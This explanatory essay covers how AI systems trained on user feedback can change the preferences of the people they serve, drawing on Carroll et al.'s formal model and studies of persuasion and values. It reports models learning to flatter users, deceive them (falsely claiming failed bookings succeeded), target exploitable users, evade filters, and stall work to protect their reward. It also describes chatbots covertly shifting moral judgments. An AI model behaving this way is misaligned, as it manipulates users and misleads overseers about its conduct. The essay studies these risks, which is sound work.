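# Dynamic human preferences: how AI shapes the people whose needs it is meant to serve

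## What does it mean for AI to change what people want?

Designers build most consumer AI systems to give people what they want, and usually treat those wants as settled beforehand. But using a system can change what people want. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day, or watches whatever videos an app picks, may develop different opinions and tastes, and gain or lose skills. The designers then rely on this changed person to judge whether the system works. This problem is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and interests, and it has older roots in economics, psychology and philosophy.

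*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. It is unclear whether the assistant should follow her earlier request or her later one.

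In another version of the story, the assistant helped cause the change. Its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually urging her to eat well. So it soothes her and goes along with her bad eating, and Alice ends up truly satisfied. This outcome might have horrified the Alice who first asked for help.

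### Beliefs, preferences, values and capacities

Saying that Alice "wants something different now" can describe at least four changes. Her beliefs may have changed. If the assistant has persuaded her that her blood pressure is nothing to worry about, she may care about her health as much as ever but order the burger because she thinks it is harmless. Her preferences, meaning how she ranks the options, may have changed, so that she now puts the burger above the salad even though she knows exactly what it does to her. Her values may have changed. A value is a deeper and more lasting standard by which a person judges many options, so this change would affect more than what she eats. If she had stopped caring about a long life, she would probably skip her check-ups too. Finally, her capacities, meaning what she can do unaided, may have changed. After a year of relying on the assistant to refuse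 burgers for her, Alice may still want to eat well but no longer be able to turn one down by herself.

The assistant receives the same request in each of these cases, but they seem to call for different responses. A false belief calls for correction and a lost capacity perhaps for practice, while a changed preference may only require providing the burger.

Carroll and colleagues put beliefs, preferences, emotions and anything else that affects a person's evaluations into a single "cognitive state", because current methods for inferring what people want do not separate them. They are uneasy about the result, since it would be odd to say that someone's tastes have changed when they have just eaten breakfast and no longer want it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) instead models beliefs separately from preferences. It cites the pair's earlier research on students, whose preferences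 about education partly rested on mistaken folk theories and shifted once someone corrected the mistakes. The distinction seems worth keeping in mind even where no system can draw it reliably, because we can check Alice's belief about her blood pressure against facts, but not her liking for burgers.

### The loop

To train a system to serve people, developers need a stand-in for what people want. This is usually a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that score well. A programmer can write the scoring rule by hand for a game with points, but nobody knows how to write one for a good conversation. Chatbot developers instead ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will pick, and use its predictions as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.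 Recommender systems, which select and order posts, videos or products for each user, mostly get their feedback from behaviour such as clicks.

All of these methods take their signal from people, and the people do not stand still. The loop has four steps:

1. A system learns from what people choose, click on, say or rate.
2. The system acts on those people, for example by answering, recommending or refusing.
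3. The people change in their beliefs, preferences, values or capacities.
4. The changed people supply the next round of feedback, from which the system or its successor learns.

Systems adapt to their users at different speeds. A click can alter a recommender's next page within seconds. Ratings of a chatbot's answers may go unused for months until the next round of training, although a chatbot that stores notes on its user can adapt sooner. Either way, as Kanwal and Tran put it, the system becomes part of the process that generates the signals it is supposed to optimise.

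Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, is a familiar product of the first step. When raters choose between two answers, flattery can win the comparison, and training then makes flattery more common. Carroll and colleagues interpret sycophancy in roughly this way, and they group it with an overly authoritative tone and the hiding of information as means by which a model can get a rater to choose its answer. Flattery then has effects of its own at the third step. If the assistant tells Alice every evening that she has earned a treat, she may well give it a high rating and also eat more treats. (Whether training gives a system an actual incentive to change people, beyond changing them by accident, is the question for which Carroll and colleagues built their formal model of changing reward functions.)

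A system could break the loop of responding to its own influence by learning Alice's wishes once and never updating them, but it would then miss changes that it did not cause. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a personalised assistant that aims strongly at its users' historical preferences will drift further out of alignment as the users and their society change. For example, an assistant that still enforces a diet after Alice's doctor has withdrawn it is no longer much help to her.

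### Influence and the no-AI baseline

Alice might have gone back to burgers even without the assistant. Kanwal and Tran list many ways that preferences shift with no AI involved. Hunger changes what people choose. People plan to wait for a better option while both options are far off, then change their minds when the more immediate reward comes within reach. What people care about also changes between adolescence and old age. Comparing Alice before and after she got the assistant therefore cannot show that the assistant changed her.

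Carroll and colleagues write that to say a system influenced someone, one must answer the question "relative to what?" Their baseline is how the person's evaluations would have evolved without the system, which we can call the no-AI baseline. Influence is any difference from that baseline, whether good or bad. By this definition, a tutor that gets a student to love chemistry and an app that gets a user to love gambling have both influenced someone.

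Carroll and colleagues model the baseline as a policy under which the system does nothing at every step, and they concede that such a policy is hard to ground in practice. For example, an assistant that does nothing when Alice asks for fast food has in effect refused her, as her earlier self requested, whereas without an assistant she would have phoned the restaurant. Kanwal and Tran add that the right comparison depends on the setting. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, and by the same reasoning one could compare Alice's assistant with a dietitian. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention works poorly when a person's current path already includes serious harm, such as addiction.

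Even a well-defined baseline can't be observed directly, because nobody can watch Alice live through the same year both with and without the system. Researchers instead compare groups, ideally by assigning people at random to use the system or not. These comparisons become harder as more people use it.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had difficulty repeating an experiment on software developers because some were unwilling to work without AI. The original study, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced developers about 19% slower. The follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without access to AI. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks because they might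 have to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR judged the new results an unreliable guide to the tools' current effect. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the refusals worse, though METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause. The experiment was designed to measure speed rather than preferences, but the refusals themselves look like a change in preference. One participant compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If using AI makes people unwilling to work without it, those whose preferences have changed most are the most likely to be missing from any comparison group.

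A system can also affect the comparison group used to study it. When Twitter began to personalise its home timeline in 2016, it left a random 1% of users on the old chronological timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) used that group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to measure how far personalisation extended the reach of political posts. But people in the group still saw what users with personalised timelines chose to share. Huszár and colleagues expect this spillover to shrink the measured difference between the groups, so their figures probably understate the true effect. Twitter had also used earlier results from the same experiment to improve its ranking, so the treatment changed in response to the measurement.

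Removing the system does not necessarily restore the baseline either. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned almost 5,000 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved a combined index of their political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, a small shift. Switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect, even though this comparison had about three times as many participants. Part of the explanation is that the algorithm led users to follow conservative activist accounts, which they kept following after it was switched off. Users had chosen their original feed or stayed with the default, so the two groups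 may differ in other ways. But a researcher who had only switched the algorithm off could easily have concluded that it had no influence.

Experimenters may also have good reasons to use a comparison group that sees AI output. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice about other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the "Baseline" group read a fixed AI-generated answer. This design isolates the effect of conversation, as intended, but it doesn't show how either group would differ from people who had seen no AI output.

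At best, then, experiments can estimate what happens when Alice goes without an assistant in a world where her friends have assistants and restaurants advertise through recommender systems. They can't show how she would have turned out in a world without assistants or recommender systems, because any control group would be drawn from the present world.

### From fixed tastes to constructed preferences

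In 1977 Stigler and Becker gave economists a reason to leave such questions alone. They proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and thought that apparent changes in taste could usually be explained by prices, incomes or accumulated experience. In their view, someone who comes to love classical music has become better at listening to it. An economist taking this approach to Alice would look for what she had learned, or what had become easier for her to get, before concluding that she wanted something new.

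The assumption of stable tastes was useful because it stopped economists, who had no good theory of how tastes form, from explaining away every failed prediction by saying "their tastes changed". But a determined theorist can explain away failures under this assumption too, by finding some hidden skill or cost that accounts for the behaviour. In his 1998 survey *Endogenous Preferences*, Samuel Bowles argued instead that markets and other economic institutions not only allocate goods but also shape the values, tastes and personalities of the people who live under them. "Endogenous" means that the preferences arise inside the system under study. On this view, an economist cannot judge an institution only by how well it satisfies preferences that it helped to produce.

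Psychologists went further and questioned whether people have settled preferences at all. Kanwal and Tran review this work under the three axioms that preferences are layered, dynamic and constructed.

"Layered" means that people hold several kinds of preference at once, and that these can conflict. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, so their word "preference" includes values. Alice can want a burger tonight, intend to follow her meal plan, think of herself as someone who keeps promises, and value her health. "Dynamic" means that each layer changes over time, as with hunger and ageing, and that acting on a preference can change it. After choosing between two things, people often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less.

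The most important axiom for AI is that preferences are constructed, meaning that people often form them while interacting with tools, other people and the questions they are asked. In a classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read its mortality rate, though the probabilities were identical. Expressed preferences also depend on whether an experimenter asks people to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. An assistant that asks Alice "Shall I keep to your plan?" may get a different answer from one that asks "Shall I order the usual burger?", because each question partly shapes the preference she expresses.

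This evidence also suggests limits to how easily preferences change. According to Kanwal and Tran, choosing changes preferences mostly when they were already weak or uncertain, and abstract values are relatively persistent. When the wording of a question affects someone's answer, the effect may not last beyond the questionnaire. The studies give good reason to expect AI systems to affect what people want, especially when people have not made up their minds, but they are not enough to predict how large or lasting the effect of any particular system will be.

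The philosopher Ian Hacking described a similar difficulty in the sciences that study people. His 2006 essay *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, calls the people under study "moving targets" because investigations interact with them and change them. Hacking named this the looping effect. His main example is multiple personality. When psychiatrists began to diagnose it around 1970, a patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and the higher number had become part of the standard description that psychiatrists used to recognise new patients.

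Alice's assistant can produce a loop like this with a single person. Suppose its developers measure what Alice wants in January, get it exactly right, and build the assistant to supply it. By June, five months with the assistant have partly shaped what she wants, so the January measurement may be out of date because the developers acted on it. They can measure again, but their product will have influenced the new result, and acting on that result may change her further. The process may eventually settle, with Alice content and the assistant's predictions correct. That could happen because the assistant adapted to Alice or because Alice adapted to the assistant, and her feedback would look the same in both cases. Repeated measurements can track changes in what she wants, but they don't show how much of the change the assistant caused.

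## Why would a system trained to satisfy people learn to change them?

If training counts only Alice's ratings, it doesn't favour an assistant that adapts to her over one that gets her to adapt to it. The formal model of Carroll and colleagues shows when changing her leads to higher ratings than adapting to her.

### A decision problem in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that scores every step. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects the most reward on average over H steps. H, the optimization horizon, is how far ahead the system counts rewards.

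The reward function in this standard version never changes. That is fine for chess, where checkmate is worth the same however long the game has lasted. To describe people, they use a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world, such as what is in Alice's fridge.
- Θ, the set of cognitive states that the person can be in, each written θ.
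- A, the actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ when the system takes action a in state s with a person in cognitive state θ.
- Rθ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ.

The transition function makes Alice's mind, like her fridge, part of the environment the system acts on. Each cognitive state also has its own reward function, so the same event can have several scores. For example, Alice in a resolute mood can score what the assistant should do when she craves a burger differently than she would during the craving.

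A DR-MDP leaves open which of these scores a system should maximise. In practice the training method decides, often without anybody having thought about it. When a recommender system learns from clicks, each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. Adding up the clicks over the whole horizon gives

U = Σ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), for t = 0 to H − 1,

where θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step t. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward, and it is one of eight objectives that they compare.

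### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Each version of Bob scores the two actions differently:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

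Bob starts out natural. If the system never influences him, it earns 10 at every step, or 10H over H steps. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, natural Bob scores the first step at −100, but influenced Bob scores every later step at +100, for a total of 100(H − 2).

| Horizon | Never influence | Always influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
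| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he starts out strongly opposed to it.

A system can learn to change people without anyone intending it. The developers asked for high ratings, and the system can't predict Bob's ratings well without learning, at least implicitly, how he changes. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour brings the highest total rating. Changing Bob raises that total only because the changed Bob does the scoring. If natural Bob scored every step, showing him conspiracy theories would lower the total by 100 each time, with no later gain.

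Carroll and colleagues reject the objection that −100 understates Bob's dread of becoming a conspiracy theorist. They argue that if he gave a score low enough to outweigh all the happy steps that follow, he would be voting strategically, exaggerating in proportion to the horizon. Influenced Bob could exaggerate his own scores in reply, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

The deeper problem is that real-time reward adds up scores from a person's different selves as if they used the same scale. Suppose a person starts out giving the system 5 points for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her, but influence would turn her into someone who gives 25 for doing nothing and 20 for influencing her. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system earns more by changing her into someone who gives higher scores,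 even though both selves would rather it did nothing.

An incentive to change someone isn't always bad, though. Carroll and colleagues use the same numbers for the story of Diana as for Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges when she is tired but is glad of them once she is energised. Many people who side with natural Bob would side with energised Diana, so we can use the mathematics to identify an incentive for influence without learning whether the influence is bad.

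### How far ahead the system looks

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1, for finite problems with two cognitive states, no randomness and a change that cannot be undone. (Bob falls just outside these conditions because doing nothing changes him back, but the arithmetic is much the same.) Let θ₀ be the person's starting cognitive state and θ₁ the influenced one. Let s₀ be the starting state of the world and s₁ its state just after the act of influence. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from s and θ. The theorem states that if there is a policy π for which

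r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε > 0,

where the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never influence the person, then for a sufficiently long horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence the person.

If the changed person would give higher scores on average than anyone could get from the unchanged person, a system that looks far enough ahead will make the change. The proof relies on the fact that making the change takes a fixed number of steps and loses a fixed amount of score, while the advantage afterwards keeps growing with the horizon. The size of the loss therefore affects only how long the horizon has to be. If natural Bob scored his conversion at −10,000 instead of −100, influencing him would still give a higher total score at horizons of 113 steps or more.

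This makes short horizons look attractive, and they do help in two ways. If wearing down someone's convictions takes 20 conversations, a system trained on horizons of ten conversations can't learn how to do it. And even when a system can influence someone within its horizon, there may be too little time left for that influence to increase the system's total reward, as with Bob when the horizon is one or two steps.

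But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does later. Carroll and colleagues' example is clickbait, which gets clicks today but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest article gets 2 clicks a day, clickbait gets 3, and a disillusioned user clicks once a day whatever the system shows. A system that looks one day ahead picks clickbait. A system that looks ten days ahead can get 20 clicks from honest articles, but only 12 if it shows clickbait on the first day and disillusions the user. In this example the longer horizon removes the incentive to show clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

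Lengthening the horizon could also introduce a new problem. A system that plans far enough ahead to account for clickbait driving users away may also be able to learn that habit-forming content keeps them. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hypothetical, and say it is still an open question whether real recommenders find such strategies. They also construct a case in which influence is impossible at a horizon of 1, possible but not optimal from 2 to 5, optimal from 6 to 15, and no longer optimal from 16 onward. A developer therefore can't assume that lengthening or shortening the horizon will make a system safer without knowing what kinds of influence the system can have.

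### Incentives and side effects

A system can also change people without gaining anything by it. Alice's assistant might make her more interested in cooking just because it keeps mentioning recipes, with no effect on her ratings. One way to tell whether a system gains from changing someone is to ask if it would lose anything were that person's mind left unchanged by its actions. Bob's system would lose everything it gained by influencing him. The experiment on X's feed is hard to classify because its results do not show whether the shift in users' political attitudes brought X any extra engagement.

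*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early account of how a system can have such an incentive without acting on it. Its example is a recommender whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender could improve its score by making better predictions or by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. The incentive to drive users away is "present" whenever doing so would improve the score. It is "revealed" if the recommender would find the strategy given enough training, and "hidden" if it would not, for instance because it never observes how its choices affect who comes back.

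In their simplest experiment, Krueger and colleagues had a program guess two random numbers, each of which averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for both. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. Programs trained in the ordinary way didn't exploit this. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Although the scoring rule was the same, these learners often made the worse guess in one round to score better in the next. In a simulated news service, built so that users' interests would always drift somewhat, the same outer loop made the drift earlier, faster and larger.

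Krueger and colleagues tried again to hide the incentive by rotating learners between separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed long enough to benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. They also point out that removing an incentive to change people is different from forbidding change, because a recommender without the incentive may still change its users by accident. They often prefer such a recommender to one with an incentive to preserve people's preferences, which might interfere with changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

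Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a system has an incentive to change a person whenever every optimal policy changes that person relative to the no-AI baseline, even if the change adds nothing to the score. They chose it partly because accidental effects can be just as harmful. This definition helps someone who wants to know whether a system will change people, but a developer looking for a remedy still needs the narrower definition, because hiding an incentive does not prevent side effects.

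### What training on user feedback has produced

These arguments assume that a learner finds the best policy, but real training may not find it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations lasted one or two turns and began from about 128,000 different prompts in four settings.

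In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage users who wanted support for things like drug use or theft. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme. In the booking setting, its tool returned an error, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

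Only some of this influence is the kind that Bob suffers. The therapy and political users already had the wishes or opinions that the model endorsed. The advice setting is closer, because the model changes what the user does, and the user then rates it more highly. But Williams and colleagues set up the experiment so that users who took the harmful step enjoyed it, which they concede is unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that training will teach a model to influence users when doing so earns reward, but it doesn't measure how often influencing real users would earn reward.

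A system may learn harmful behaviour even if few users reward it. In a further version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

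The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked poorly. In one experiment, safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. They improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also used a second model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the trained model from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. When the researchers let a trained model reason in a private scratchpad, it almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but it gives a reviewer little warning that the advice is harmful.

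The study had no real users, but a related problem appeared in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

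The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in its A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version. The update combined several changes, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also didn't report whether a few days of flattery had changed anyone.

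*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison, made at Meta, of three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted "love" reactions, the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. In a live test, the version with a moderate weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version with none, and the one with a heavier weight received 28% more, but their scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, and when the researchers pushed the training too far, the model began saying goodbye and sending love, which prompted hearts without making its replies better.

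In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained its failure by saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This is the same remedy as for clickbait, and it should work if people tire of flattery, but they may not. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that a version of GPT-4o labelled "HH" won its A/B tests because users came back more often, although the team in charge of the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. Return visits are already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. If flattery brings people back, training a system on longer-term measures would reward flattery more.

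### Can a chatbot trained on single replies plan to change anyone?

A good objection to applying Bob's case to chatbots is that developers have mostly trained them on single replies. With a horizon of one step, nothing that happens to the user later affects the score, so training doesn't reward a chatbot for converting someone like Bob.

That conclusion holds only if natural Bob scores the first step. But people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, when it may already have changed their minds. If Bob scores the first step after it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, influencing him gets a reward of +100, compared with +10 for doing nothing, even with a horizon of 1. The model doesn't need to plan ahead, because the persuasion and the reward both happen within one reply.

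Repeated retraining can also make a system that seems short-sighted behave like one that plans far ahead. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that does no planning and always picks the item with the best predicted effect on a long-term measure, such as how long the user will keep watching in that session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it converges on the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose. Carroll and colleagues caution that in practice predictions are noisy and users and content keep changing, which may weaken the effect.

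Chatbot companies run a comparable loop when they test new versions and keep those that people use most. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of Meta's social chatbots, developed with the stated goal of increasing engagement. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth. Ratings from trained annotators supplied the main reward, but the developers also selected training examples by predicting whether a user would continue the conversation. After the launch, each new version learned partly from people who had been talking to earlier ones. This process resembles the outer loop of Krueger and colleagues, with a product team choosing which versions to keep. It could favour chatbots that make people want to chat more, even if no single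 round of training optimises for anything beyond the next message.

Some developers have already moved beyond scoring isolated replies:

- Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, trains its Composer model on how users respond to it in real work. daily.dev, a site for software developers, reports that a new version comes out every five hours. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it lost nothing for code that it had not written. Cursor noticed and changed the reward. The company now plans to learn from longer interactions.
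- *EIBench* (2026) introduces a method for training chatbots over whole conversations, with rewards that depend on how a simulated user's emotional state changes from turn to turn. Here a change in the person is the explicit goal, so nobody needs a theorem to find the incentive.
- The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender that learns by reinforcement directly from users' behaviour, which raised the time people spent in the app by about 0.3%. Its developers argue that this reduces the risk of the system gaming its reward, because the feedback reflects users' real preferences. That addresses errors in a model that predicts feedback, but it would not help Bob, whose clicks on conspiracy theories would be perfectly real.

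Still, there is much less evidence for long-range influence than for short-range gaming of feedback. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with one or two steps. They blame their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they have not shown this. Han and colleagues also found that very long-term signals, such as whether a user stays with the product, can be much harder to predict from a model's replies than heart reactions are.

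It is also unclear how far findings in one setting apply to others. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found less consistency when comparing six frontier models across 13,590 scenarios in six environments, from negotiations to agentic workflows. A model's rank for manipulation in one environment barely predicted its rank in another, with an average correlation of 0.055, where 1 means an identical order. The study tested finished models under different instructions and incentives, so its results are not direct evidence of what training teaches. But they suggest that a developer who finds no manipulation in one kind of task should not expect to find none in another.

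Researchers lack evidence about whether chatbots change what their users want. A week-long A/B test can show that people talk to a new chatbot more than to the old one. To find out whether the new chatbot changed what those people want, researchers would have to measure their preferences before they used it and again some time after they stopped.

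## Do AI systems change what people value and prefer?

Few experiments measure people's values before they use a chatbot and again some time after they stop. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did so with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. The researchers instructed their chatbot to change people's moral judgments, which should make any effect easier to detect than in everyday use. Others have studied the effects of chatbots instructed not to steer anyone, chatbots that flatter, a month of daily conversation, and social media feeds.

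### A chatbot told to change people's minds

Participants in the experiment by Teng and colleagues read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. For each act, they rated how immoral it was from 1 to 9, talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating without revealing its aim. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts once more.

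The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for severity if it was below 5. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot argued for one or the other at random.

| | First rating | Right after the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for severity (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

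The rule for choosing the direction makes these numbers weaker evidence of lasting persuasion than they appear. Ratings are noisy. Someone who gives an act an 8 may be in a harsh mood, and would probably rate it slightly lower on another day even if nobody had argued with her. Someone who gives it a 3 would probably rate it higher. This effect, called regression to the mean, would move ratings here in the same direction as the chatbot. The steady average for the unrelated chats does not rule it out, because it combines high and low first ratings, whose movements largely cancel out.

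To account for regression to the mean, Teng and colleagues ran a supplementary analysis that split the acts with unrelated chats by first rating and compared high ratings with high ones and low with low. Right after the conversation, ratings had moved further when the chatbot argued than when it made small talk. The difference was statistically significant in both directions, though only barely for leniency (p = 0.045). Regression to the mean therefore probably doesn't explain the whole immediate change. It may still explain part of it, because people who have spent five minutes talking about cats can simply repeat their first rating, while people who have been discussing the act are more likely to judge it afresh. A neutral discussion of the same act would have been a better comparison.

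The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings that nobody had argued against also fell, while the ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between the two sets of ratings also narrowed. To show that some of the gap remained, they would need to compare the total change from first rating to last in both sets, and they don't report that test.

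They do report that a "persuasion index" was still higher for the acts the chatbot had argued about, at 0.158 compared with 0.030 for the others. This index divides the change in a rating by the first rating. For the acts the chatbot argued about, a change in the direction it argued for counts as positive. For the others, a rise counts as positive and a fall as negative. Suppose someone first rates two acts 8 and 4, and two weeks later rates them 7 and 5 for no particular reason. Her average index would be 0.19 if the chatbot had argued for a lower rating of the first act and a higher rating of the second, but 0.06 if it had not argued about either. Regression to the mean could therefore produce a difference like the reported one without any persuasion.

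Teng and colleagues also say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but ratings at the end did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation. Randomly choosing which way the chatbot pushed ratings for each act would have avoided most of these difficulties, because ratings drifting towards the middle would then have moved in the chatbot's direction about as often as against it.

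It is also unclear whether the experiment changed anyone's values. Participants judged eight particular acts. When the chatbot argued for leniency, its instructions were to raise points such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure he was under and whether the harm could be undone. A participant could accept these points and judge the manager less harshly while caring about fairness as much as ever. The chatbot also slightly shifted participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, but two weeks later those ratings were no different overall from the ratings after the unrelated chats.

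### A chatbot told not to steer

*Deflecting the Value Compass* measured values more directly. It compared talking to a chatbot about someone else's dilemma with reading a fixed AI-generated text. The 200 American participants went through three rounds. In each round, they read a new dilemma from someone seeking advice, wrote a reply, and filled in part of a standard values questionnaire, which describes various people and asks how similar the participant is to each. In one dilemma, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy.

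Only the second round involved AI. The researchers randomly assigned 150 people to talk with a chatbot for up to ten minutes and 50 to read the text. They told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend a decision or argue for any value.

The questionnaire measures how important each value is to a person relative to their other values. The researchers compared how much weight people gave to personal values, such as independence and success, and to social values, such as security, tradition and care for others. People who had talked with a chatbot shifted towards personal values, compared with those who had only read. The shift was 0.51 standard deviations for ChatGPT, 0.46 for Claude and 0.37 for Gemini, which psychologists would call small to medium. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, regression to the mean should affect every group about equally.

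Nobody used AI in the third round, which typically took about six minutes. By the end of it, the differences between the groups had almost disappeared.

The temporary shift came mainly from people putting more weight on their own success. Their concern for others hardly changed in absolute terms and fell only relative to their other values. The researchers suspect that the chatbots pass on the individualistic outlook that earlier studies found in commercial models, but they did not test this explanation. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the shift may have come from spending more time on the dilemma.

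### Momentary priorities and lasting values

The researchers explain why the shift faded by distinguishing a person's general ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values active during a particular judgment. Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant about a job abroad. The conversation dwells on her career, so ambition matters more to her than usual, but by dinner the effect has worn off. That would be a momentary shift in value priorities. If her values had changed lastingly, ambition would still matter more to her months later, in decisions unrelated to the job or the assistant.

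This distinction helps explain why a chatbot's effect could last two weeks in one experiment and only minutes in another. Teng and colleagues asked people about the same eight acts each time, so someone who had decided that the manager wasn't so bad could remember that conclusion and repeat it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, each round had a new dilemma and new questionnaire items, so remembering an earlier answer was little help. A conclusion about one case can easily outlast the frame of mind in which someone reached it. The chatbots also had different instructions, and a chatbot told to pursue a goal may have a more lasting effect than one told only to help people think.

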